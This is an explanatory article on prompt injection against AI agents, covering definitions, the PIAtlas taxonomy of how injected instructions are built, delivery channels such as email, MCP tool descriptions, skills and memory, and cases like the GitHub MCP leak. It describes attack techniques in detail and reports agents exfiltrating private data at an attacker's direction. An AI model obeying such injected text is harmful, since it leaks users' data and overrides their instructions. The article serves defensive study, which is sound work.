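# Prompt-injection taxonomies and their use in live demonstrations against AI agents

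## What is prompt injection, and why are agents exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The software passes text written by an outsider to the model along with instructions from the people the software serves, and the model acts on the outsider's text as if it were one of those instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how these attacks are built, notes that the security foundation OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for such applications in every edition of its list since 2023.

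Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send emails, click buttons or run code. A chatbot that follows a hostile instruction produces bad text, but an agent may use its tools to carry the instruction out.

### From a request to an unwanted email

A language model only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions, in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps. The program first gives the model the user's request and instructions from the operator (whoever built the application). It may also fetch background documents, and the model may reason in writing about what to do. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and specifies the inputs to it. The program executes the call and returns the result to the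 model, and the loop repeats.

Everything an agent gathers during a task goes into its context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The context includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results and memory. Conventional programs have isolated channels for different inputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps them all in the same context, separated by text markers.

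Suppose an operator offers an email assistant that can search, read and send mail, and a user asks it to summarise the inbox.

1. The context holds the operator's instructions and the user's request, both legitimate.
2. The model writes a call to the tool that fetches messages, and the program runs it.
3. The messages enter the context. A stranger wrote one of them, and it tells the assistant to send the meeting notes to an outside address.
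4. The model processes the whole context again. It should write the summary and treat the stranger's sentence as something to report. Instead it writes a call that searches for the meeting notes.
5. The program runs the search and the notes enter the context. The model writes another call, this time to the sending tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient.
6. The email goes out. The model may then write the summary after all, in which case the user may notice nothing.

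The assistant had permission to make all of those calls, and nobody stole a password or exploited a bug in the mail program. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, includes nearly the same hypothetical case, with tax documents instead of meeting notes.

The injected text, which many sources call the payload, is everything the attacker writes into the context. The request is the action the attacker wants the agent to take, here sending the notes. Delivery is the channel and form in which the text arrives, here an email. The construction is the wording and formatting that make the model comply, which Damianakis and Psounis sort into six kinds.

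### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis give a formal definition. Write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s stands for the operator's instructions, u for the user's message and d for retrieved data. The model should follow s and u, and treat d purely as material to work on. An attacker inserts a text x. If x sits in u, because the person using the system typed it, the injection is direct. If x sits in d, because a third party planted it in content the agent reads, the injection is indirect. The attack succeeds when the model's response R breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user meant by u, and so achieves the attacker's objective O. The attacker therefore looks for the x that maximises

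Pr[ J(R, O) = true ],

where J is a fixed test of whether R achieves O. The formula contains a probability because models sample their output at random, so the same injected text can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

A customer who tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar is attempting a direct injection, and the operator could lose money. The inbox case is an indirect injection, in which the stranger never opens the application and the user is harmed. Agents are especially exposed to indirect injection because so much of what they read comes from people their users do not know.

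Whether a sentence counts as an injection can depend on what the user wanted. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) imagine a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a given address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A defence that inspects only the sentence cannot distinguish the two situations.

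### Injection is not jailbreaking

A prompt injection overrides an operator's or user's instructions, whatever the attacker's goal, while a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get material its developer trained it to refuse. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules but no safety rule. The theft of the meeting notes is also only an injection, since the assistant could properly send those notes if its user asked. Damianakis and Psounis's example of something that is only a jailbreak is the "grandma" exploit, a role-play that coaxes out forbidden material, when someone sends it to a model that has no operator's instructions to override. An email that got an assistant to write something its safety training forbids would be both an injection and a jailbreak.

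In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the vendor, such as a chatbot reciting a recipe for napalm, when their own application and its users' data are at risk. His usage is somewhat narrower than the formal definition above. He treats the mixing of trusted and untrusted content as the essential feature of injection, and classes most cases of a user directly tricking a model as jailbreaking.

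### An order of authority that models only approximate

Vendors do publish an intended ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer who built the application (the operator), then the user. Tool results, quoted passages, file attachments and images have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* likewise names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties on whose behalf its model acts. The details vary and there is no common standard, but in the inbox case the operator is clearly meant to outrank the user, and the stranger's email is meant to have no authority.

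The words "by default" matter, though, because a user can delegate authority to content. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file. Another user may tell an agent to apply the steps on a company wiki page without knowing that an attacker has edited it. In such cases, OpenAI asks the model to use judgement by ignoring instructions unrelated to the task, following those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and checking with the user when the side effects could be serious. Banning all instructions in retrieved content would be simpler but would disrupt a good deal of ordinary work. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing tests because they suppress retrieved content, but do badly on tasks where the agent has to act on that content.

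More seriously, nothing in the model enforces the ranking. Training makes the model tend to follow it, but OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), including the markers that label the stranger's email as a tool result, and computes which token is likely to come next. Injected text can imitate trusted text. Wang and colleagues also describe it drawing weight away from the operator's instructions in attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the context influences the output.

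### The name, and why the comparison behind it fails

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He asked it to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the joke phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He chose it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless program executes it. According to The Economist, quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison and others coined the term independently.

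Academic work followed quickly. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the application's task, from prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, where the attacker puts hostile text in material that an application will retrieve.

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because the programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database never executes the input. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted instruction and input as separate parameters but was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison had added a note saying that such a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the architectures of the time.

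In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a cure. A database treats commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view a language model is inherently confusable. Injection may therefore never be totally mitigated, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

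Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells an agent.

Both statements predate the current models. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation it had commissioned of its newest models in the coding tool Claude Code. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded with the tool running in a mode that screens actions automatically. Willison would like independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could stop an attack that persuades the agent to install a malicious software package. The result is impressive for the 72 scenarios tested, but the models still have no boundary between instructions and data, and David C's argument rests on that absence.

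### Three conditions for data theft

When an injection gets through, the damage it can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The email assistant meets all three with a single mailbox, which holds the meeting notes, accepts mail from anyone, and can send mail.

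Removing any one condition prevents the theft, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests, though injected text can still enter the context and distort an answer. Finding every outbound channel is hard. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and loading an image sends a request that can carry data to an outside server.

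The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker could get an agent to delete files if it reads untrusted content and has a tool that can delete them, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

### The main defences

| Defence | How it works | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | The developer trains the model to prefer higher-ranking instructions when texts conflict | The model summarises the stranger's message and does not act on it |
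| Marking untrusted text | The program wraps or labels outside content so that the model can recognise it | Each email arrives inside tags that identify it as data |
| Detector | A separate classifier or model inspects text for injections | The detector flags the message before the assistant reads it |
| Information-flow control | Rules outside the model limit what content from untrusted sources can cause | The program blocks an email whose recipient came from a stranger's message |
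| Narrow permissions | The operator gives the agent only the tools and data that the task needs | An assistant that only summarises has no sending tool |
| Human confirmation | The agent pauses before a consequential action and asks the user | The user sees the outside address and refuses |

Training, marking and detection make a successful attack less likely. David C describes all of them as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, and he is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases. The number of possible texts supports his caution. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, and an attacker needs only one that works. This is also why Willison regards a detector that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by web security standards.

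Information-flow control and narrow permissions can still work when injected text controls the model's output. David C repeats the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A random correspondent cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading that correspondent's message should not be able to either. This makes the assistant less useful, because it cannot answer the mail it has just read. Information-flow control also depends on labelling sources correctly. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker inside the organisation, whose email the system treats as trusted.

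OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask the user before it sends an email, but people approve such requests too readily. In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, and that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to argue for its own automatic screening, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. Even so, a refusal rate that low makes human confirmation hard to rely on as a safeguard on its own.

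## How is an injected instruction built?

A defence that catches one way of wording an injection may miss another, so anyone testing an agent needs to know the different ways. In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts attacks only by how they are constructed, not by how they are delivered, what they aim to achieve, or how the attacker found the text. It therefore groups an instruction in an email with one on a web page if the same trick makes the model comply.

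Another survey, by Wang and colleagues, instead groups 37 attack papers by how the attacker produced the text, and puts 16 of them under hand-written templates. Most of the inbox variants below would also belong in that category, though they exploit different weaknesses and need different defences.

### One request, six parts to change

Damianakis and Psounis began by fixing the request (send the meeting notes to an outside address) rather than by collecting and grouping attacks. They then asked what else in the stranger's email an attacker could change to make the assistant comply.

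PIAtlas treats the model as making six decisions: how to read the text, where the text came from, how it ranks against the instructions the model already has, how much weight to give any reasons it offers for obeying, what situation the model is in, and what form the reply should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and PIAtlas has one class for each part. The classes divide into 34 techniques, which are ways of changing the part, and 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms such as a family of phrases or a file format.

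This account simplifies how models behave, and Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that a neural network contains six separate steps. The account has some outside support, since OpenAI's Model Spec gives models guidance on five of the six decisions, all except legibility.

### The six classes

**Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself. Developers train models to follow instructions, but the models are poor at telling legitimate instructions from untrusted text. The simplest case is an undisguised command to send the notes, with no reason given. The stranger's email could also declare the assistant's earlier instructions cancelled, present sending the notes as the last routine step of writing a summary, or set a standing rule that takes effect when a certain word appears later in the inbox. Developers respond by training models to rank instructions and by monitoring for signs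 that the model has drifted from the user's task.

**Structural spoofing** changes where the text appears to come from. Chat models learn a format in which special markers show who is speaking, and they can treat text that imitates the format as if it came from the speaker it imitates. The email might contain a line laid out like a message from the operator, a forged exchange in which the assistant has already agreed to send the notes, or a fake tool result that lists the stranger's address as the forwarding address. The defence against spoofing is to mark untrusted text or pass it to the model through a separate field. Spoofing can also weaken the defence against the previous class, which is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The model relies on the markers to identify the source, so forged markers in a tool result can override that ranking.

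**Obfuscation** makes the text hard to inspect while keeping its meaning. Many detectors classify only plain text, mostly in English, and developers include few encoded or reworded attacks in training, but the model can still read them. The stranger could write the request in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, and ask the assistant to decode it. The stranger could also write it in French, as a verse, or in pieces for the assistant to join, or paraphrase it to avoid the words a filter looks for. Defenders can convert text to a plain form before inspecting it, and flag encodings or statistically unlikely strings. Those measures should work better on Base64 than on a fluent paraphrase, which contains nothing to decode.

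**Social engineering** gives the model a reason to comply. Models learn from human writing, in which people yield to authority, urgency and flattery, and later training rewards the models for being helpful. The attacker may claim to be the system administrator, say that the user has already consented, or warn that a deadline is two minutes away. Developers can train models to resist persuasion. They can also check authority outside the context, for instance by having the program look up whether the sender is an administrator, because the model cannot tell from the email alone.

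**Scenario framing** changes the situation in which the model judges a request. Models are trained to act by default as an assistant helping a user, and much of their cautious behaviour depends on that scenario. Because they are also good at role-play, an injected instruction can substitute a different one. The email might tell the assistant that it is now a mail-forwarding program, or that it is running in a sandbox where no message is really sent. Developers can defend against this by training the model to behave the same way in any scenario and by limiting the personas it will adopt.

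**Output coercion** constrains the form of the response. A model chooses each token based on what it has already written, so a reply that opens by agreeing tends to go on to comply. The email could demand such an opening, or forbid the assistant to ask the user for confirmation. A classifier can inspect the output, the operator can restrict who may supply the first words of a reply, and the program can reject output that does not fit the expected form. Forbidding confirmation works only if the model decides when to ask, not if the program always stops before sending mail.

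Nearly all these defences work on the text or on the model. An information-flow rule against emailing an address supplied by a stranger would stop all six variants, because it blocks the email whatever made the model comply. But when Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, those that restrict the agent's actions either cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Text-level filters cost little to run but failed against sophisticated manipulation of the wording.

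### Rules for the hard cases

A class label applies to the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, so one email can have several labels. If two definitions seem to fit the same stretch, the part it changes determines the label.

A claim of authority can fall into either of two classes, depending on how it is written. If the stranger writes in ordinary prose that he is the administrator, he gives the model a reason to comply, which is social engineering. If he puts the request under a label that imitates the operator's messages, he changes its apparent source, which is structural spoofing. The distinction matters because a program that removes forged labels would stop the second email but not the first.

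| The email... | Class | A close neighbour | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that its human author holds a certain role | Social engineering | gives the assistant a new role | Scenario framing |
| argues that refusing would be wrong | Social engineering | simply forbids refusal | Output coercion |
| fakes something the assistant has already said | Structural spoofing | dictates what it must say next | Output coercion |
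| marks the instruction as important | Instruction manipulation | invents a real-world deadline | Social engineering |
| asks the assistant to translate a passage that holds the request | Instruction manipulation | states the request in a foreign language | Obfuscation |
| cites a real-world purpose, such as an audit | Social engineering | sets the request in a fictional world | Scenario framing |
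| falsely calls the address a registered backup | Social engineering | falsely says the assistant is in a test environment | Scenario framing |

White text on a white background hides an instruction from people, but the model receives it as ordinary text. Damianakis and Psounis therefore count this trick as delivery, which falls outside the taxonomy. Invisible Unicode characters count as obfuscation because they reach the model. An order to conceal the action from the user is part of the request, because it is another thing the attacker wants done.

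Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, since the other tests rely on the decoded words, and then check for spoofing, coercion, framing and social engineering. Instruction manipulation comes last and is the default class for any text that passes none of the other tests.

### The corpus and the labels

To compare the scheme with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. The datasets held 868,374 records. Removing exact duplicates left 444,498 distinct attack instructions, a collection they call PICorpus.

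The instructions are less varied than one might expect from the total. About 94% come from four datasets of competition entries, some of which are not attacks. Most are in English, and the indirect injections disproportionately target email assistants. The selection also included only datasets whose licence permits redistribution. The largest known collection, more than 40 million entries to a game run by the security company Lakera, remains private.

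Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 templates, only a small part of the corpus. A template is an attack text with a placeholder for the specific request. They took 4,663 of the templates from 13 benchmarks and call these the curated set. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attempts to its defences.

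A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the templates. For each template, it picked every technique that applied from the list of 34 and quoted the words that showed each one. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear word for word in the templates. On a trial set of 64 templates, two runs of the model agreed almost perfectly.

Damianakis, the first author, then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or the source of each text. The measure of agreement is

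F = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a counts the labels that both assigned, b those that only the language model assigned, and c those that only Damianakis assigned. A score of 1 means that the two sets of labels are identical. The result was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

Excluding instruction manipulation, which occurs in 98% of the sample and is hard to get wrong, makes little difference to the first figure. The published counts then give about 0.96. The model and Damianakis also rarely disagreed at the four difficult boundaries that Damianakis and Psounis singled out in advance. They chose opposite sides of a boundary on only two templates, and neither case involved confusing authority in prose with authority faked by formatting.

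Agreement is weaker when every label on a template must match. The two labelers gave the same full set of classes to 87.3% of the templates, but the same full set of techniques to only 56%. The language model also applied the obfuscation and social engineering labels somewhat too often. Correcting for this lowers the share of social engineering in the competition sample from 67% to 59%, the largest shift for any class. The broad counts by class are therefore usable, but claims about a single technique need more caution.

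The check shows that a language model given the written rules applies them much as one of their authors does. It cannot show whether two people who didn't write the rules would agree with each other, because there was no second annotator. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this, and add that they have not compared different labelling models. Even perfect agreement would not show that the classes match what happens inside a model, because people can apply categories consistently even when those categories don't reflect how the model works.

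Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program would group the templates in a similar way without the labels. They suspect that the space of possible attack texts divides into dense regions, one for each kind of construction, separated by sparse gaps. To look for these regions, they used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They instructed it to represent each curated template's rhetorical strategy, not its topic, then used a program to sort the results into 33 clusters.

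The clusters agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This was modestly better than grouping the templates by benchmark, which scored 0.40. Within one benchmark, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 48% of the time, against 9% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, below the 4.8% for random pairs. The encoder was evidently responding to each benchmark's house style. The test therefore offers some support for the classes within a dataset but almost none for regions that extend across datasets.

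### How the classes combine

Real attack texts usually mix constructions. One template in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, is written to look like a message from the user asking for one extra step before the main task, and a tag around the message presents it as a notice to the model. The template combines three classes in a few lines: social engineering, instruction manipulation and structural spoofing.

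The median curated template uses two classes and three techniques, 77% use one or two classes, and none uses more than five. Instruction manipulation appears in nearly all templates, most often with structural spoofing (1,633 templates) or social engineering (1,360). Obfuscation and output coercion almost never occur alone, presumably because an encoding or a forced opening needs an instruction to go with it.

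Agent Security Bench (ASB) has a lot of influence on these figures. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates, built by putting 400 tool names into five wrappers, and each uses only one or two classes. Without ASB, the share of templates with one or two classes falls from 77% to about 59%. In the LLMail-Inject sample, the share is 23%. Texts with only one or two classes are therefore typical of what researchers write for benchmarks, and much less typical of what people write when trying to beat a defence.

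There are few common pairs, so a red-teamer who has tested each class alone could try those pairs next instead of every possible combination. Damianakis and Psounis present this as an implication for test design, but they have not shown that it finds successful attacks faster.

### Why a common construction need not be a dangerous one

Obfuscation is the rarest class in the curated set, at 252 templates (5.4%), but this doesn't show that defenders can leave it until last. If one of ASB's five wrappers had encoded the request, the count would have risen by 400 and obfuscation would have looked more than twice as common, with no change in the threat to any agent. In the LLMail-Inject sample, 69% of templates use obfuscation.

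Dataset counts also include both failed and successful attempts. In the two competitions whose organisers recorded results, about 2% of distinct entries succeeded. A construction could be common in the corpus because it works, or because people tend to try it first.

The danger of an injected instruction has to be measured for each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The model's family and training explained more of the difference than its general capability did. The same forged operator's message may therefore be a serious threat to one assistant and harmless to another, a difference that cannot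 be identified by classifying the text alone.

The request matters too, and PIAtlas deliberately holds it fixed. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that pursue a fixed target with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to the user's own task. On AgentDojo, with a single attempt, fixed-target attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8% of cases, while attacks close to the task succeeded in 13.7%. Claude Opus 5 was more resistant, but the success rate against it also rose, from 0.7% to 3.4%. In the inbox case, an assistant that reliably refuses to mail the notes to a stranger might still follow an instruction to leave an important message out of the summary. Testing all six classes with only the request to mail the notes would not reveal that weakness.

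### Are six classes enough?

Damianakis and Psounis call their count of six classes a heuristic approximation and treat the set's completeness as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, resist description as a technique of an existing class, recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and have a kind of defence aimed at it that differs from those aimed at the other classes. Two classes merge if models turn out to process both parts in a single decision, or if the techniques of one all fit within the other. They accept that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, though this would blur the difference between a reason to comply and a changed situation.

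Their best argument for keeping the classes separate is that each part can change while the other five stay the same. They illustrate this with a plain version of the inbox request and six variants, each with one part changed. They also argue that the six classes are complete, because none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh.

That second argument is weaker than it looks. Nearly half of those categories (709) were left out of the taxonomy because they described delivery, goal or some other axis. Within the taxonomy, anything that fails the other tests counts as instruction manipulation, and the labelling model could choose only from the existing list. An unfamiliar attack would therefore probably receive an existing label, and nobody would notice the need for a seventh class. Under the fourth condition, even an attack that used a new mechanism would not qualify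 until somebody had devised a defence specific to it.

One existing technique already fits PIAtlas badly. Some attackers use an optimisation program to find strings of meaningless tokens that push a model towards compliance. PIAtlas classifies these strings as obfuscation, which it defines as keeping an instruction's meaning while making it harder to inspect. But the strings have no readable meaning to keep, and the entry describes them as acting on the model's processing, not on inspection. Damianakis and Psounis reply that optimisation is a search method, and that the strings work through the mechanisms already named. For example, one well-known optimiser looks for strings that force the reply to open with agreement, which is output coercion. That may be right for this optimiser, but it has not been shown for such strings in general. The gap matters because 14 of the 37 attack papers that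 Wang and colleagues reviewed use automated optimisation of some kind, six of them with access to the model's gradients.

Better evidence would come from inside the models. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system that searches through PIAtlas, cites three such findings. During an injection, particular attention heads (components that control which earlier text the model draws on) shift from the original instruction to the injected one, which fits instruction manipulation. Keeping a model's internal activity close to its usual assistant persona helps it resist persona-based jailbreaks, which fits scenario framing, although jailbreaks are a different attack. The paper also cites support for structural spoofing, but nothing comparable for the other three classes.

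Models represent injected text written in the user's style as though the user had written it, even inside tags that mark it as a tool result, and the degree of this confusion predicts whether the attack succeeds. This supports the idea that apparent source matters, but it also raises a problem for the definition of structural spoofing. PIAtlas classes an unlabelled message in the user's voice as social engineering, on the ground that only formatting can fake a source. If style alone can make a model mistake a stranger for the user, the model distinguishes prose from formatting much less clearly than an annotator does, and a defence that only removes forged labels would leave part of the spoofing in place.

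## How does an injection reach an agent, and what does it try to change?

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how injections reach an agent, but defenders cannot ignore it. Anyone who can write to a source the agent reads can attempt an injection, and each source needs its own controls.

### Delivery channels

Most obviously, an injection can reach an agent through the ordinary content it reads for its user. An attacker can plant one on a website they don't own, because shops and forums publish reviews and comments from strangers. The agent may also receive the page's source code, including HTML comments that the browser does not display, so it may read text that the user does not see.

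Email is an even easier route, because the attacker needs only an address. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email product Superhuman AI that closely resembles the running example. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, injected text in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The product allowed images from the Google domain that also hosts Forms, so an image request could submit data to a form. Superhuman has since issued a fix. Calendar invitations can also carry injections, because the sender writes the title and description that an assistant reads when it checks the user's day.

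Documents can hold injected text in their metadata as well as on the page. Outsiders can add text to code repositories through bug reports, comments and proposed changes (pull requests). Agents that work from screenshots can also pick up text in images. Willison links to a report by the security team at Brave, a browser company, which found that Comet and other AI browsers were vulnerable to invisible instructions in screenshots.

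An attacker may also be able to plant text in the agent's own tools, which systems tend to trust more than a stranger's email. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which every tool comes with a description of what it does. The agent's software puts these descriptions in the context before the agent uses any tool, so a malicious tool can inject text without running. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how control codes can hide part of a description from someone reading it in a terminal. The version of Anthropic's Claude Code that the firm tested did not filter out these codes.

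Skills are files of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, and users can install skills written by other people. The security researcher Johann Rehberger points out in *Scary Agent Skills* (Embrace The Red, February 2026) that a skill's name and description enter the context from the start, while the rest enters only when the agent uses the skill. He also notes that an agent with permission to create files can write a new skill for itself or for other agents. A compromised agent can therefore pass instructions to another agent through a skill, as it can through a message.

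Stored memory lets injected text outlast the session in which it arrived. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker without access to the memory store can plant malicious records by sending the agent queries. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of memory attacks, and how long the injected text persisted, varied substantially between systems and models, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about another.

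### One sentence, two requests

The same sentence can be an injection or a legitimate command, depending on what the user asked for. If a project partner emails to ask for the meeting notes, the assistant should send them if the user told it to deal with whatever the partner needs, but not if the user wanted only a summary of the email.

A detector that receives only the email has to give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. Suppose a share q of the users who get this email have told the assistant to act on it. Blocking the email is then wrong in q of the cases, and letting it through is wrong in the remaining 1 − q if the assistant obeys. More training data cannot bring the detector's error below the smaller of those two numbers unless the detector also receives the user's request.

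Chang and colleagues classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that handles it, including the system's trust policy, tools and memory, so the same text can have different labels in different settings.

### Nine two-way distinctions

Chang and colleagues describe each attack by nine distinctions, each with two possible values. They included a distinction only if no other distinction could express it fully and if changing its value affected what a defence must inspect, where it can intervene or what it assumes. The labels record what the attacker intends, so they stay the same when an agent behaves differently from one run to the next.

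| Distinction | The stranger's email in the running example | A version with the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted: an outside sender | Trusted: a colleague's account |
| Pieces | One email holds the whole request | One email asks for a draft containing the notes, and a second asks the assistant to send the draft to the outside address |
| Visibility | Visible in the body | Hidden in an attachment's metadata |
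| Readability | Plain English | Base64 |
| Condition | None | Applies only if the user asks about the meeting |
| Stored state | A single action | A rule, saved in memory, to send all future notes |
| Topic | The notes have nothing to do with the summary | The assistant should send the stranger the summary itself |
| Effect | Adds actions: a search and a sent email | Changes only content: the summary recommends the stranger's address for questions about the notes |
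| User's task | The user still gets the summary | The assistant should skip the summary |

An injection's source, its visibility and whether it is stored depend on the system. A rule that stops outside mail from triggering a send blocks a stranger, but not someone who has taken over a colleague's account. Chang and colleagues add that trusting a source should not mean obeying everything in it, because the user's task still limits what the assistant may do. Visibility matters when a person reviews the material, because a user who checks the email as the mail program displays it won't see text in the metadata. A detector that receives the whole file might catch it. If the assistant has saved a rule from the email, deleting the email does not remove the rule, which may enter a later session as trusted guidance. The operator then has to control what the assistant writes to memory as well as what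 it reads.

The number of pieces, readability and conditions of an injection are mostly properties of its text. Splitting a request across emails defeats a detector that inspects each one separately, since each half can look harmless. Encoding helps the attacker when the model can decode text that the detector cannot. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on Claude's computer-use feature, in which a PDF of setup instructions contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the command in plain text, but decoded and ran it when it was encoded in Base64 and ROT13, a simple letter substitution.

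Conditional injections defeat another kind of check, used by some defences, that runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still tries to send the notes, the instruction must have come from the inbox. An injection triggered only when the user mentions the meeting does nothing during this test and acts later, once the user mentions it.

The other three distinctions depend on the user's task. An on-topic instruction is harder to separate from the material the user asked about, so a program that removes suspicious text may also remove text that belongs in the summary. The distinction between actions and content matters for defences that fix a plan before the assistant opens any mail. A plan to read and summarise blocks an unexpected send but allows any summary, including a false one. When a plan includes sending an email, checking that the assistant called the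 right tool does not show that it used the right recipient. A user who receives a correct summary has little reason to check the sent folder.

An injection is hardest to notice when it changes only the content of the agent's output and leaves the user's task intact, as in a summary that is accurate except for one added recommendation. It passes checks on the agent's actions and on whether the task was finished. Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 test cases to be conditional, on-topic and content-only, and some succeeded against a model that had resisted all the originals.

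Nine distinctions with two values each allow 2^9 = 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each for an email assistant. The examples illustrate what an attacker might intend and are not records of attacks that worked. Chang and colleagues don't claim that the list of distinctions is complete. They suggest that agents handling images and audio may need one for the medium, and that groups of agents may need one for whether an injection spreads.

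### An issue, a skill and a spreadsheet cell

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through its official MCP server. The demonstration account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game, where anyone could file an issue. In an issue quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and proposed a remedy that involved reading all the author's repositories. When the user asked about the open issues, the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and opened a public pull request. It contained details of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

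GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because the server had worked correctly. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It proposes that once an agent has worked with one repository in a session, the program should block calls to any other, whatever the issue says. That would have prevented the leak, though it would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs was promoting its own product for enforcing such rules, but the reasoning applies to any program that can enforce them.

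Chang and colleagues label this attack on-topic because it used the same GitHub workflow that the user had authorised. But they tell their annotators that sharing a platform or a tool does not make two tasks the same topic. The label is defensible if the user asked the agent to resolve the issues, since the attacker had presented the leak as a way to resolve one, but much less so if the user only wanted to know what the issues said. Topic is probably the least settled of the nine distinctions.

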